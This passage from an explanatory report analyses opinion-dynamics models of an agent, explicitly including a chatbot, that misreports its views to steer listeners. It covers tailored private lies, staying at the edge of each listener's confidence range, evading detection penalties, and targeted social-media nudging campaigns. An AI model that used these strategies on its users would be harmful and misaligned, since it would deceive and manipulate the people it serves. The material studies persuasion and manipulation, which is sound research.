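The swings can be large. Suppose all 49 members start at 0.5, with P = 1 and ν = 0.001, and the agent first reports -1. The members reach 0 at about time 20, as they would without a penalty. The agent then moves away from -1 only gradually, and the members continue to about -0.25 at time 43 before turning back. When they cross 0 again, at about time 71, the agent is reporting 0.6, so they overshoot in the other direction, to about 0.15. With an honest agent, they would have been at 0.21 at time 43 and 0.12 at time 71. Most of the advantage of misreporting is gone, although the agent still benefits if the vote happens to fall at time 20.

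Above the threshold the swings stop, but the agent may get stuck at its opening position. With ν = 1, the members pass the target at time 20 as before, but by time 200 they are at about -0.96 because the agent has barely moved from -1. In the limit of infinite ν, the report never changes and the population ends up where the agent began.

The opening report therefore matters a great deal, but the penalty does not determine it, because there is no earlier report to compare it with. Glendinning and colleagues took it from one of the other versions of the model. In their runs with P = 1 − x², an opening from the version without a penalty led to oscillations at both ν = 0.000001 and ν = 0.001, and the reports then settled on the truth. Openings from the versions with the distance penalty and the penalty on inconsistent reports also led to oscillations, but the agent's success differed considerably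 between them. A result obtained with this penalty should always come with the opening report that produced it.

Evidence on how people react to reversals suggests that their reaction depends on more than speed. *When Can Political Parties Credibly Change Their Policies?* argues that voters also look at the direction of a change. A party that moves to an unpopular position is hurt by it, which suggests principle, while a move to a popular one suggests opportunism. The squared speed is the same in both directions. In the model, the agent drops its extreme position just when its listeners have arrived at the target, so it moves toward what they already think, which is the direction that looks opportunistic. Reactions also depend on the kind of commitment. Adams, writing for the University of Utah, describes research led by Tamar Kreps in which audiences saw leaders as hypocritical when they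 took a moral stance and later changed their minds. A cooperative member who calls a rise in the charge unjust would then have more to lose by a reversal than one who calls it unnecessary, so the model would need a larger ν for that member.

### Reports that change unlike a listener's

Everybody else in the population changes their mind as they listen, so an agent whose stated opinion never moves might stand out as much as one whose opinion jumps. Glendinning and colleagues therefore tried a penalty on changing in an unusual way. They suppose that listeners understand how opinions form and can work out how an ordinary person who held the agent's stated opinion would move:

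e_i = (1/N) Σ_{j≥2} P(y_i, x_j)(x_j − y_i)

The agent pays for the squared difference between this expected speed e_i and the actual speed of its reports:

Ψ = (1/N) Σ_{i≥2} ½(dy_i/dt − e_i)²

They present this as a plausible argument and cite no psychological research for it. The assumption is strong, because a listener would have to know everyone else's opinions and the rule by which those opinions change to notice anything odd.

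As the penalty ν grows, the agent's stated opinion moves just as an honest listener's would. In the simulations with the interaction function P = 1 − x², the agent still brought the population to its target at ν = 0.000001, but not at ν = 0.001. Of the five penalties, 0.001 is the only one that Glendinning and colleagues report as preventing consensus at the target with this function.

The reason is that an honest agent succeeds by staying at the target while everyone else adjusts. The penalties on distance and on inconsistent reports allow this, since an agent that always tells everybody the truth incurs neither. Even the penalty on speed allows the agent to stay put once its reports have reached the truth. The penalty considered here, however, penalizes the agent for staying put whenever the others hold a different opinion, whether or not it is honest, because an ordinary listener would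 have moved toward them. Once the agent's stated opinion matches the group's, an ordinary listener would stay put, so the agent incurs a penalty for any attempt to lead the group away.

The agent then has little influence left. In one example, all 49 members start at 0.5, P = 1, and the agent opens with -1 under an unlimited ν. Its stated opinion rises toward theirs while theirs drop slightly, and they all settle at 0.47, the average of one opinion at -1 and 49 at 0.5.

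At a finite ν, the group still drifts toward the target, though a plot may not show it. When the whole group agrees on 0.47, a very small deviation by the agent adds a penalty proportional to its square, while the benefit is proportional to the deviation itself. Some deviation is therefore always worth making, and the best report retains a weak push toward the target. With P = 1, a step of 0.1 and ν = 0.001, the distance to the target eventually halves about every 173 time units, five times as long as with an honest agent that never moves. At ν = 0.01, halving takes about 1,730 time units. A simulation that stops after 100 time units would show a population stuck in the wrong place, and for any practical deadline that description is right. Above a ν of about 0.0002, the agent would persuade people faster by ignoring the penalty and telling the truth.

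Under P = 1 − x², a person at exactly -1 or 1 never moves, whatever they hear. If a modeller combines this function with the penalty, an agent that opens at -1 or 1 has an expected speed of 0 and can stay there without being penalised, which it could not do at -0.9. The agent usually does open at -1 or 1 when its opening carries no penalty.

The research on party positions also raises a doubt about the basic idea of this penalty, which treats moving toward the majority as normal and does not penalise it. If voters take a move toward a popular position as a sign of opportunism, the penalty leaves out behaviour that they distrust.

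### The sum of absolute misreports

An agent may care less about the size of its lies than about how many people it has to deceive. Glendinning and colleagues approximate this by replacing the square in the distance penalty with the absolute value:

Ψ = (1/N) Σ_{i≥2} |y_i − x_d|

The agent's strategy depends on whether the penalty is absolute or squared. Take P = 1 and a target of 0. In the cooperative, a misreport of size s moves a listener at distance d about 0.002s closer to the target, which lowers the cost function by about 0.002·d·s. The absolute penalty adds ν·s. Both terms are proportional to s, so an agent using one-step control either lies as much as it can or not at all, and it lies only to listeners further from the target than ν/0.002. With ν = 0.0005, it misreports to everybody beyond 0.25 and is honest with the rest. As ν grows, it deceives fewer people, and eventually nobody.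 The squared penalty on a very small misreport is close to zero, so under that penalty the agent lies a little to everyone who is not yet at the target.

The absolute value has no derivative at 0, so Glendinning and colleagues could not use the method that gave them formulas for the other penalties. They used predictive control instead, in which the agent plans several steps ahead and replans after each step. With ten listeners and a horizon of the current step plus the next three (H = 3), each plan consists of 40 numbers.

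They search for a good plan with a particle swarm, a method that needs no derivatives:

1. Create a number of candidate plans, called particles, each with a random velocity. At the first time step the plans are random too. Later ones start from the previous reports with some random variation.
2. Calculate the cost of each plan.
3. Record the best plan each particle has found so far and the best plan anyone in the swarm has found.
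4. Adjust each particle's velocity toward both of these records, by random amounts, and move the particle.
5. Repeat until the cost is low enough or the permitted number of rounds runs out.

In the experiment, Glendinning and colleagues tested the absolute and squared penalties, each under P = 1 − x² (ν = 0.0155) and under bounded confidence with a radius of 0.2 (ν = 0.0225). The listeners' opinions started at -0.932, -0.885, -0.883, -0.431, -0.387, -0.275, -0.208, 0.177, 0.716 and 0.986, and the target was 0.

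Under P = 1 − x², the agent told large lies to between two and four listeners at a time with the absolute penalty, and smaller lies to all ten with the squared penalty. In both runs it lied most at the beginning and later stopped altogether. Surprisingly, with the absolute penalty it spent little time on the listener at 0.986, who was furthest from the target. Glendinning and colleagues suggest that it left this listener to the others, whose average of about -0.35 lay beyond the target and so pulled the listener toward it. Another reason is that P is only 0.028 at 0.986, so a lie moves this listener about one thirty-sixth as far as the same lie would move somebody at 0, where P = 1.

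Under bounded confidence with the absolute penalty, the agent concentrated on the listeners at 0.716, -0.885 and 0.986. Glendinning and colleagues describe the strategy as lying to the nearest listener who is in contact with an extreme one, and letting that listener pass the influence on. This fits the lower end, where the listener at -0.885 is within 0.2 of the one at -0.932. It fits less well at the upper end, because the listeners at 0.716 and 0.986 are 0.27 apart, too far to influence each other at the start, so the agent has to target both. With the squared penalty, the agent chose similar listeners but also lied directly to the one at -0.932 and told many small lies to listeners near the target. With either penalty, it lied for much longer than under P = 1 − x², because the listeners had so little contact with one another.

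The comparison is suggestive, but at the same ν the squared penalty is more lenient as well as differently shaped. For any lie smaller than 1, the square is smaller than the absolute value, so the penalty on a lie of 0.2 is 0.2ν in the absolute form and 0.04ν in the squared form. The search is also random. Under bounded confidence, a large lie that reaches a distant listener and no lie at all can be almost equally good, and Glendinning and colleagues obtained quite different solutions with the same settings. The broad pattern of few large lies against many small ones agrees with the calculation for a single step, but the choice of one particular listener over another is much weaker evidence.

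The absolute penalty also doesn't measure the number of lies, since ten lies of 0.1 incur the same total penalty as one lie of 1. The planning horizon H affects the outcome too. With a large H and P = 1 − x², the agent learned to lie to everybody at the start and to nobody afterwards, which limited the number of time steps with lies but not the number of people lied to. If the aim is to limit the number of people deceived, a strict cap on that number is more suitable. Glendinning and colleagues leave that cap, and one on the number of time steps with lies, for future work.

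### Matching the penalty to the situation

A penalty can represent a private burden, such as effort or a bad conscience, or the risk that somebody notices the misreporting. Only the risk of discovery requires an observer, and a modeller who includes it should ask what information that observer has. In the cooperative, members who hear the agent only in private and never compare notes cannot detect inconsistent reports, so the risk of discovery would not justify a large ν on inconsistency. An observer who does not know the agent's true opinion also cannot measure how far its reports depart from it. Outside enforcement is a separate problem when the agent is a chatbot, because other users do not see its private conversations.

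The same weight ν has different effects under different penalties. A ν of 0.001 limits distance only loosely, but it is enough to stall an agent that must change its opinion as the other agents do. To compare penalties, a modeller should choose each ν so that the agents achieve the same result, such as the same time to halve the distance, and then compare their reports.

| Penalty on | What it represents | What an observer must see to enforce it | What it prevents |
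|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the true opinion | Effort or discomfort that grows with the size of the lie | The agent's true opinion and its reports | Large lies; small ones remain worthwhile |
| Differences between reports | The risk that listeners compare what they heard | Reports to at least two listeners at the same time | Contradictory reports; the agent may still tell everybody the same lie |
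| Speed of change | Loss of trust after a reversal | Successive reports to the same listener | Sudden reversals; the agent may hold on to a lie for too long |
| Change unlike a listener's | Suspicion of someone whom the group does not influence | Successive reports, all listeners' opinions and the rule by which they change | Holding out against the group, even honestly |
| Sum of absolute misreports | The wish to deceive few people | The agent's true opinion and its reports to every listener | Lies that bring little return; large lies to a few people remain |

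## Listeners who ignore distant views

If listeners take every opinion into account, the agent's best report to a member of the cooperative at 0.5 is -1, a drastic cut. Under bounded confidence with a radius R of 0.2, that member listens only to opinions between 0.3 and 0.7 and ignores both -1 and the honest answer of 0. Within that range, a report pulls harder the further it is from 0.5. The agent's best report is therefore 0.3, a smaller rise than the member favours.

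Once the listener has moved a little, the agent reports a slightly lower figure, and it repeats this down the scale. Glendinning and colleagues found this strategy in simulations with R = 0.2 and a small penalty, and describe the agent as hugging the edge of the listener's confidence interval. The agent understates its disagreement until the listener is 0.2 from the target. The target is then at the edge of the listener's range, so the agent's best report is the truth. After that the agent overstates again, for example by reporting -0.1 to a listener at 0.1.

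Leading listeners this way is slow. A report at the edge of a listener's range moves the listener at speed R/N, which is 0.004 in the cooperative. If all 49 members start at 0.5, they reach 0 after 125 time units, compared with 20.3 when they take every opinion into account. If the vote were held at time 20, they would still be at 0.42. But an honest agent would leave them at 0.5 forever, so here they reach the target only if the agent misreports.

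In the continuous-time equation, an isolated member, whom only the agent can influence, moves as slowly as the rest. In Hegselmann and Krause's original version, which works in rounds, isolated members are the easiest to lead. An isolated member at 0.5 who hears 0.3 moves to 0.4, and reaches 0 in five rounds. Forty-nine members who agree with one another would need about 125 rounds, because each averages the agent's report with 49 opinions equal to their own.

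The agent also needs much better information than it does when listeners hear everything, where it mostly needs to know which side of the target they are on. A report even slightly beyond the edge of what a listener will hear has no effect. Suppose the agent's estimate of a listener's opinion can be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. If it aims exactly at the estimated edge, the listener ignores half of its reports, and the average pull falls from 0.2 to about 0.09. If it aims 0.05 inside the estimated edge, the listener hears every report and the average pull is 0.15, so the agent keeps three-quarters of its speed.

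### When a lie is worth its penalty

The model can also include a penalty on the squared distance between the report and the truth. For a listener further than R from the target, the report at the edge of the range is both the smallest lie that has any effect and the one with the strongest pull. The agent therefore either reports the edge or tells the truth, which this listener ignores.

Glendinning and colleagues compare the cost of the two options over one time step. The agent misreports if

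(x_lie − x_d)² + 2ν(y − x_d)² < (x_truth − x_d)²

where x_lie is the listener's opinion after the step if the agent reports y, and x_truth is the opinion after the step if it tells the truth. The lie has to reduce the squared distance to the target by more than the penalty adds.

To turn this into a limit on ν, let a = Δt/N and let D be the listener's distance from the target. Let B be the neighbours' total pull on the listener towards the target, which is the sum of the gaps between the listener and everyone within R. This assumes that the listener is furthest from the target, so no neighbour pulls outwards.

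1. If the agent tells the truth, only the neighbours move the listener, and the new distance is D − aB.
2. If the agent reports the edge, the new distance is D − aB − aR.
3. The size of the lie is D − R.
4. The lie is worthwhile if (D − aB − aR)² + 2ν(D − R)² < (D − aB)².
5. Expanding the squares and solving for ν gives

ν < ν̃ = (Δt/N) · R · [D − (Δt/N)(B + R/2)] / (D − R)²

This is the level in Proposition 5.1 of Glendinning and colleagues, in slightly different notation. They prove that the whole population reaches consensus at the target if ν is below ν̃, calculated for the listener who starts furthest from the target. Lying to that listener is the hardest to justify, and the greatest distance from the target never increases, so an agent willing to lie to that listener at the start remains willing to do whatever is needed later.

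For a listener with no neighbours, B is 0. With R = 0.2, N = 50 and a step of 0.1, one report moves the listener by 0.0004. At a distance of 0.5, the lie is 0.3 and the level is 0.0004 × 0.4998 / 0.09, or about 0.0022. The table gives the level for other distances and the time an agent without a penalty needs to bring the listener to the target.

| Distance from target | Size of the first lie | Highest ν at which the agent lies | Time to reach the target with no penalty |
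|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0022 | 125 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.00099 | 188 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.00062 | 250 |

The level falls with distance because the benefit of moving a listener by 0.0004 grows in proportion to the distance, while the penalty grows with the square of the lie. A wider radius raises the level. For a listener at 0.5, it rises from about 0.0006 with R = 0.1 to about 0.04 with R = 0.4. Once R exceeds the distance, the listener hears the truth, so the agent can reach the listener whatever the penalty.

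For an isolated listener, the level is an exact boundary. At a ν of 0.002, the agent lies to a listener at 0.5. The lies shrink as the listener comes closer, so the agent never has a reason to stop before the truth is within the listener's range. At 0.0025, the agent tells the truth and the listener ignores it, so every step begins from the same position. The same boundary applies to 49 listeners who all start at 0.5, since they exert no pull on one another. A slightly larger ν only makes the agent slightly slower when listeners hear everything, but under bounded confidence it can make the agent fail completely where it would otherwise have fully succeeded.

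### Listeners who bring one another in

In a population with more varied opinions, consensus can survive a penalty above ν̃. Glendinning and colleagues demonstrate this with R = 0.2 and ν set exactly at the calculated level, about 0.000448. At the start the agent could not influence the most extreme listener. But this listener had less extreme neighbours, who drew the listener inwards until the agent found it worthwhile to lie, and the population reached the target. (If this run used 50 people and a step of 0.1, like several of their others, the extreme listener was about 1.26 from the target, so the target cannot have been 0.)

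For example, suppose that in the cooperative the target is 0, ν is 0.0007, one member is at 1 and the other 48 are at 0.85. The agent lies to the 48, for whom the level is about 0.0008, but not to the member at 1. The 48 are within that member's range and pull the member strongly toward their own views. In less than one time unit the member moves to about 0.92, where the lie becomes worthwhile. The agent then leads all 49 to the target.

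A member can be left behind even with a neighbour within range. Suppose the member is still at 1, but only one person is at 0.85 and the remaining 47 are at 0.67. The 47 are too far from the member to influence them, but they pull the person at 0.85 inwards at about 0.17 per time unit. That person can pull the member at only 0.003. After about four steps the gap between the two is wider than 0.2, and the member is alone at 0.999. At this distance the agent is still unwilling to lie, so it brings 48 people to the target and permanently leaves one behind. Modellers therefore have to simulate the population to find out what happens above ν̃. Glendinning and colleagues treat ν̃ as a lower bound on the true critical penalty, for which they give no formula.

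### A level that depends on the time step

The level ν̃ is roughly proportional to Δt/N. If the step shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the level for an isolated listener at 0.5 drops from 0.0022 to 0.00022, although the listener and the agent's motives are the same. This follows from Glendinning and colleagues' formula, though they do not comment on it. Like the other effects of ν under one-step control, the level seems to partly reflect how short-sighted the agent is.

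An agent that plans further ahead would accept far larger penalties. If the agent always tells the truth to the listener at 0.5 for 100 time units, the listener stays at 0.5, and the distance part of the cost is ½ × 0.5² × 100 = 12.5. The agent could instead lead the listener to 0.2, which takes 75 time units, and then tell the truth. The distances then contribute about 5.2 and the lies about 1.1ν. This plan has a lower total cost for any ν below about 6.5, roughly 2,900 times the one-step level. So a ν of 0.003, which protects this listener from one-step control, would not protect them from an agent that plans further ahead.

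The level also depends on how the cost is added up within a time step. When Glendinning and colleagues compare the two options, they give equal weight to the listener's opinion at the start and at the end of the step, but their formula for the best report in effect uses only the opinion at the end. A modeller who also uses only the end opinion for the comparison will get a level twice as high, about 0.0044 for the listener at 0.5. Glendinning and colleagues also show that the level is always positive if the time step is below 2N/(2N + 1), which is about 0.99 for the cooperative, so the usual step of 0.1 is safe.

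### One statement for everybody

So far the agent has been able to state an opinion at the edge of every listener's range, because it tells each of them something different. A speaker who makes a single public statement can do this for only one listener, or for a few whose ranges happen to coincide.

Listeners who ignore distant views slow the agent down more than they limit where it can lead them. Hegselmann and colleagues proved that one agent making one public statement per round can bring every listener to a chosen opinion, if it has enough time and faces no penalty. Their proof applies to the version of the model that works in rounds. The agent first repeatedly states an opinion exactly one radius above the lowest listener. The lowest listener moves up each time and the highest never moves further up, so the spread shrinks until all listeners are within one radius of each other and merge.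 The agent then leads the merged group to the target. With n listeners and a radius ε on a scale from 0 to 1, this takes at most (2n + 1)/ε + 2 rounds, if the starting opinions and the target lie at least ε from the ends of the scale. For the cooperative, whose radius of 0.2 on a scale from -1 to 1 corresponds to an ε of 0.1, the bound is 992 rounds.

Glendinning and colleagues ask how many misreporting agents, each limited to one public statement at a time, are needed for consensus at a given target with a given radius. The earlier proof suggests that one is usually enough if there is no deadline and no penalty for lying. Adding either makes the question harder.

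Private reports save time because the agent can lead separate groups simultaneously. Suppose 24 members of the cooperative are at 0.5 and 25 are at -0.5, with R = 0.2 and the continuous-time equation. With private reports, the agent leads both groups inwards at the same time. After 100 time units they are at 0.1 and -0.1, close enough to hear each other, and they merge almost exactly at 0. With a single public statement, leading one group and then the other takes about 200 time units. The groups would converge without help if everybody heard everybody, but under bounded confidence they stay apart unless somebody leads them.

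A public statement can also move some members away from the target. If the agent says 0.3 to attract a member at 0.5, a member at 0.15 also hears it and moves toward 0.3. The agent can avoid this by reporting to each member privately, but the two members may then compare what they heard.

### Why the best public campaign is hard to find

Knowing that a campaign can eventually succeed does not help much in finding the best one before a deadline. Hegselmann and colleagues modelled an election with eleven voters and parties at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, in which the agent campaigns for the party at 0.5. They chose numbers that looked simple and expected to solve the problem quickly.

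Three of the eleven voters start inside the target interval, from 0.375 to 0.625. The best campaign wins three voters in one round, four in two, five in three, and six in four, five or six rounds. The paper's summary table gives five for four rounds, but its detailed results include a plan that wins six. For seven, eight or nine rounds, the best plans found win eight, but a plan that wins all eleven, as the best ten-round plan does, has not been ruled out. Finding the best plan gets much harder as the number of rounds grows. Using the paper's main model, optimisation software found and confirmed the best plan in about two minutes for four rounds and 24 minutes for five, but could not finish within an hour for six. Proving that no six-round plan wins more than six voters took almost 33 hours on another computer.

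The plans that the software proved optimal support the edge-hugging strategy, because in the early rounds the agent always stood exactly one radius away from some voter. Hegselmann and colleagues therefore tried a shortcut in which the agent can only pull one chosen voter as hard as possible or state the centre of the interval. The shortcut won the largest possible number of voters in campaigns of one, two, three, five, six and ten rounds. Choosing whom to pull remains hard. The successful ten-round plan pulls the third voter from the bottom, states the centre twice, pulls voters 10, 6, 9, 3, 4 and 7 in that order, and then states the centre again. Hegselmann and colleagues saw no pattern in such sequences. A genetic algorithm, which improves plans by repeatedly altering the most successful ones, won at most eight voters when it scored plans only by the number of voters won.

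More time does not always help the agent. In one of five tests with random opinions, the agent could win five voters in a two-round campaign but only three in a three-round one, because the voters kept influencing one another in the extra round.

Rounding errors are especially dangerous in these models because the agent aims for the exact edge of its influence. When 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are stored in the usual binary format, 0.4 and 0.6 may be computed as more than 0.2 apart. Hegselmann and colleagues at first believed they had a ten-round plan that won ten voters, but it won four when they repeated the calculation with exact fractions. A simulation can avoid this error by using exact fractions or by having the agent aim slightly inside the edge. Aiming inside can also improve the result. In the four-round campaign, the shortcut won five voters when the agent stood exactly at the edge and six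 when it stood one millionth inside.

### How fast one agent can settle a population

Kurz (2018), in *Optimal control of the convergence time in the Hegselmann–Krause dynamics*, asks how quickly agents can use public statements to make a population's opinions stop changing. The population has converged when every two people either agree or hold views so far apart that they ignore each other. It can converge to several clusters, so the results concern the speed of convergence rather than steering people to a target opinion.

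Without strategic agents, n people need at most on the order of n³ rounds, and the slowest known examples need on the order of n². With one strategic agent, the upper bound falls to the order of n². The argument resembles the first stage of the earlier proof. The agent stands one radius inwards from the person at the end of a connected group, which moves that person by at least 1/(n + 1) of a radius. A connected group of n people is at most n − 1 radii wide, so on the order of n² moves are enough. The bound of Hegselmann and colleagues grows only in proportion to n because their scale has a fixed width, whereas Kurz's groups can widen as people join.

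One agent can greatly shorten the time some populations take to settle. Kurz describes a chain of n people spaced exactly one radius apart, which takes about 5n/6 rounds to settle without an agent. One agent can reduce this to the order of n^(3/4) by cutting the chain into short pieces. It pulls one person a quarter of a radius away from the next, so the two stop influencing each other and each piece settles separately. Splitting the population may be the fastest way to make opinions settle, but it prevents consensus. A short convergence time in a simulation therefore doesn't show whether the agent got what it wanted.

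Kurz shows that some populations need at least on the order of n^(2/3) rounds to settle, whatever a single agent says. These populations consist of many separate groups that each settle slowly on their own, and one agent cannot reach them all in time. With 9n strategic agents, two rounds are always enough. They can reach every group at once, but they also outnumber the ordinary people nine to one and overwhelm their influence on one another. A single agent with private reports can also speak to every group in the same round, but each listener still counts it as one voice.

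### Gradual persuasion on a social network

Chen and Zaman (2025), in *Optimizing Influence Campaigns*, apply the same strategy to social media, where an account shows all its followers the same posts but can choose whom to target. Their model gives the agent an aim, such as raising the average opinion or reducing the variance, but no true opinion. For an agent with a single follower, they use optimal control theory to show that the best post is always exactly one confidence radius from the follower's opinion, in the direction the agent wants to move them. They call this nudging. With several followers, the best post is a compromise that depends on how much the agent gains from moving each of them.

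Solving the full problem is impractical for thousands of users, so Chen and Zaman use a method that, like one-step control, looks only at the immediate gain. Such a method can miss the best plan even in a network of two people. Suppose person A is at 1, person B is at 0 and hears A's posts, and the agent can speak only to A. The best way to raise the average is to lead A all the way down to B and then bring both of them up. The short-sighted method never leads A down, because that would lower the average at first, so B stays at 0. Chen and Zaman deal with this by also letting the agent choose its followers, so that it speaks to B directly and leads B gradually upwards.

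They also found that the agent's opinion tended to jump when it switched attention between followers with different views. To keep it believable, they capped the change at 0.001 per day on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Glendinning and colleagues use a penalty rather than a strict cap. In the simulations, each post moves a follower within range by 0.3 percent of the gap, and the agent posts ten times a day. At the edge of the range, 0.1 away, the agent could move a follower who heard nobody else by about 0.003 a day, but the cap allows only a third of that. Over a long campaign the agent would end up about 0.033 ahead of such a follower, well inside the range, so the cap rather than the confidence radius would limit how fast the follower moved.

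Chen and Zaman tested the method by simulating persuasion on samples of 30,000 Twitter users from two real networks, one from the 2016 US presidential election and one from the 2019 Gilets Jaunes protests in France. They used a confidence radius of 0.1, which corresponds to the 0.2 used for the cooperative. The campaign lasted 365 days, and one agent could target up to 100 of the 1,000 most-followed accounts. They compared the method with an agent whose opinion never changed, which posted an opinion of 1 when the aim was to raise the average.

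The nudging agent did better than the fixed agent on both networks, whether the aim was to raise the average opinion, raise the variance or lower the variance. The fixed agent usually made no difference, because its opinion was outside the range its targets would listen to. In the election network, the nudging agent raised the 95th percentile of opinion from 0.85 to 0.95 when it tried to raise the average. The overall change was small, as one might expect from an agent speaking to 0.3 percent of the users. In the French network, the nudging agent chose only 7 to 16 targets, depending on the aim, although it was allowed 100. Chen and Zaman suggest that users there posted more often, which weakened the agent's influence more.

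The comparison favours nudging in two ways. First, the fixed agent chose its targets as if everybody would listen to it, so poor targeting added to the disadvantage of its fixed opinion. A fairer comparison would use an agent that holds a constant opinion but targets users whose views are close enough for them to listen. Second, the simulated users followed the confidence rule that the nudging method relies on, so the test shows how much an agent can gain from knowing the rule if people follow it, but not whether they do.

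Chen and Zaman also ran a test that comes close to measuring what private reports add. They divided the same total of 100 targets among ten agents with ten targets each, or 100 agents with one each. Each target still heard from one agent posting ten times a day, so the additional effect came from better-tailored messages and a different choice of targets. Both arrangements did better than the single agent for every aim. In the election network, ten agents shifted all opinions between the 75th and 95th percentiles upwards, whereas one agent had shifted only the top.

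However, ten agents reduced the variance more than 100 did, so complete privacy was not always best. Chen and Zaman prove that an additional agent can never hurt if all the agents choose their targets and posts optimally, and they attribute the weaker result with 100 agents to their short-sighted method. In these simulations, an operator could get much of the benefit of private messages by sorting people into a few groups with similar opinions and leading each group separately.

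## Large populations and rival misreporting agents

Grouping people by opinion also makes large populations easier to model. The full model has one equation per listener, and each equation includes every other listener's opinion. With 5,000 people, a computer has to process about 25 million pairs at every time step and choose 5,000 reports. A density instead records only the share of listeners who hold each opinion. Glendinning and colleagues divide the opinion scale into about 500 narrow bands and calculate how the share in each band changes, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of listeners.

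With this simplification, the agent's reports become a function y(x), so everybody with opinion x hears the same thing, and the model doesn't track what each person heard before. A penalty on sudden reversals requires that history, so for large populations Glendinning and colleagues use only the penalty on the squared distance between the report and the truth.

### From encounters to a density

The derivation starts with two people meeting. A listener at x who meets another listener at x′ moves to

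x_new = x + αP(x)(x′ − x) + noise

Here α is half the time step. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out. It averages zero and fades away at -1 and 1, so it cannot push anybody off the scale. When a listener meets the agent, the report y takes the place of x′. The agent chooses y to minimise the cost of that one encounter, which gives

y = x_d − (α/ν) P(x)(x_new − x_d)

Building the best choice into the encounter itself is the method that Albi and colleagues used for leaders and followers.

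The comparison on 500 people tested this substitution. In each step of the pairwise version, a listener met the agent with probability 1/500 and otherwise met a random listener. Opinions followed much the same paths as in the full model, with orders of magnitude less computation, but the pairwise version left listeners further from the target at time 100. Glendinning and colleagues attribute the agent's weaker performance to its ignorance of how listeners affect one another.

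A simpler reason may be that the agent's average pull is half as strong under the pairwise rule as published. In the full model, the agent moves every listener by (Δt/N)P(y − x) in each step, while under the pairwise rule each listener has a 1/N chance of moving by (Δt/2)P(y − x). The agent's reports hardly differ between the versions. With a target of 0, a step of 0.1 and the ν of 0.00001 used in the test, both agents report an extreme to anyone more than about 0.05 from the target. Doubling the frequency of meetings with the agent would make the comparison fairer.

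To get from single encounters to the whole population, Glendinning and colleagues use a Boltzmann-type equation. Physicists developed the original for colliding gas molecules, and Giuseppe Toscani applied it to opinions in 2006. Let f(x,t) be the density of listeners, so that the area under f between two opinions is the share of listeners between them. For any quantity φ that depends on a person's opinion, the equation says:

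rate of change of the average φ = η_T × (average change in φ when two listeners meet) + η_L × ρ × (average change in φ when a listener meets the agent)

The constants η_T and η_L set how often the two kinds of encounter happen. Setting φ = 1 confirms that the population size stays constant. Setting φ = x gives the average opinion, and setting φ = x² shows how spread out opinions are.

ρ is the agent's influence on a listener relative to the combined influence of all the other listeners. In the cooperative, ρ is about 0.02 because the agent is one voice against 49. The density model keeps ρ fixed as the population grows, which suits a chatbot better than a member of an assembly. For a chatbot, ρ has to be estimated from evidence of how much conversations change its users' opinions.

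The Boltzmann-type equation is still awkward to solve, so Glendinning and colleagues make each encounter weaker and encounters more frequent in the same proportion. They set α = ε, ν = εκ and the variance of the noise to εζ, let the encounter rates grow like 1/ε, and then let ε go to zero. The result is a Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a density drifts and spreads. If both kinds of encounter are equally frequent, it reads

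∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x { [ P(x)(m − x) + ρP(x)(1 + P(x)/κ)(x_d − x) ] f } + (1 + ρ)(ζ/2) ∂²/∂x² [ D(x)² f ]

The m − x term pulls listeners toward their own average m, and the x_d − x term pulls them toward the target x_d. The last term spreads them out through noise, which D(x), usually 1 − x², weakens toward the ends of the scale. Meeting the agent twice as often has the same effect as doubling ρ, so opinion data alone cannot distinguish the two.

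Unlike ν, the rescaled penalty weight κ keeps the same meaning when the time step changes. In the pairwise model κ = 2ν/Δt, and the matching ratio in the full model is νN/Δt. For the cooperative, ν = 0.002 and Δt = 0.1 give κ = 1. At this value, the agent in the density model reports -0.5 to a listener at 0.5, as it did in the full model. Even with the rescaled penalty, the agent still looks only one encounter ahead.

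### The speed-up over honesty

When P is constant, the average opinion follows a simple rule. Encounters between listeners leave it unchanged, because each moves toward the other by the same amount, and the noise averages out. Only the agent's pull remains:

dm/dt = ρP(1 + P/κ)(x_d − m)

The solution is

m(t) = x_d + (m(0) − x_d) · e^(−ρP(1 + P/κ)t)

The average approaches the target exponentially from any starting point. For an honest agent, κ is infinite and the rate is ρP, so misreporting multiplies the speed by 1 + P/κ. Without noise, the density of listeners' opinions also shrinks to a spike at the target. *Control strategies and trends to equilibrium for kinetic models of opinion dynamics* (2025) finds the same kind of convergence in a model driven by people's social activity, where the population's average opinion approaches that of its leaders under uniform interaction.

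It looks as if a small enough κ could make the agent as fast as it likes, but the formula holds only while every report stays between -1 and 1. In the limit of weak encounters, the report is

y = x_d + (P/κ)(x_d − x)

Take P = 1 and a target of 0.5. The listener who calls for the largest overstatement is at -1, and the report to that listener is 0.5 + 1.5/κ. It stays at or below 1 only if κ is at least 3. Glendinning and colleagues' general condition, written in terms of κ, is

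κ ≥ (1 + |x_d|)/(1 − |x_d|)

The speed-up has a ceiling of 2/(1 + |x_d|), found by substituting the smallest permitted κ. A smaller constant P allows a smaller κ but gives the same ceiling. The last column of the table uses the cooperative's ρ of 0.02.

| Target | Smallest κ the formula allows | Greatest speed-up | Time to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 17.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 1.6 | 21.7 |
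| 0.5 | 3 | 1.33 | 26.0 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1.05 | 32.9 |
| 1 | honest agent only | 1 | 34.7 |

Under the formula, misreporting can at most double the speed for a target of 0 and increase it by a third for a target of 0.5. These limits come from the formula's reliance on the listener at the far end of the scale, and shouldn't be quoted as limits on misreporting itself. If the target is 0, the truth pulls a listener at 1 with a strength of 1, and a report of -1 pulls with a strength of 2. The same report pulls a listener at 0.5 three times as hard as the truth does.

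An agent with a smaller κ can still misreport, but the modeller then has to clip its reports to the permitted range and can no longer use the simple solution. With κ = 0.1 and a target of 0, the formula gives an elevenfold speed-up, but for listeners who start at 0.5, clipped reports are only 3.8 times as fast as honest ones. That is still well above the ceiling in the table.

When P varies from person to person, misreporting helps least with the people who are hardest to move. The extra pull from misreporting is proportional to P² because a lower P makes the agent lie less and also reduces the effect of the lie. With P = 1 − x² and κ = 1, misreporting adds 19 percent to the honest pull on someone at x = 0.9, compared with 75 percent for someone at x = 0.5.

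### Opinions that never quite settle

With noise, the listeners never all agree. Their opinions settle into a fixed distribution around the target, in which the agent's pull and the listeners' pull on one another balance the random influences. For P = 1 and D = 1 − x², the width of this distribution depends on a single number:

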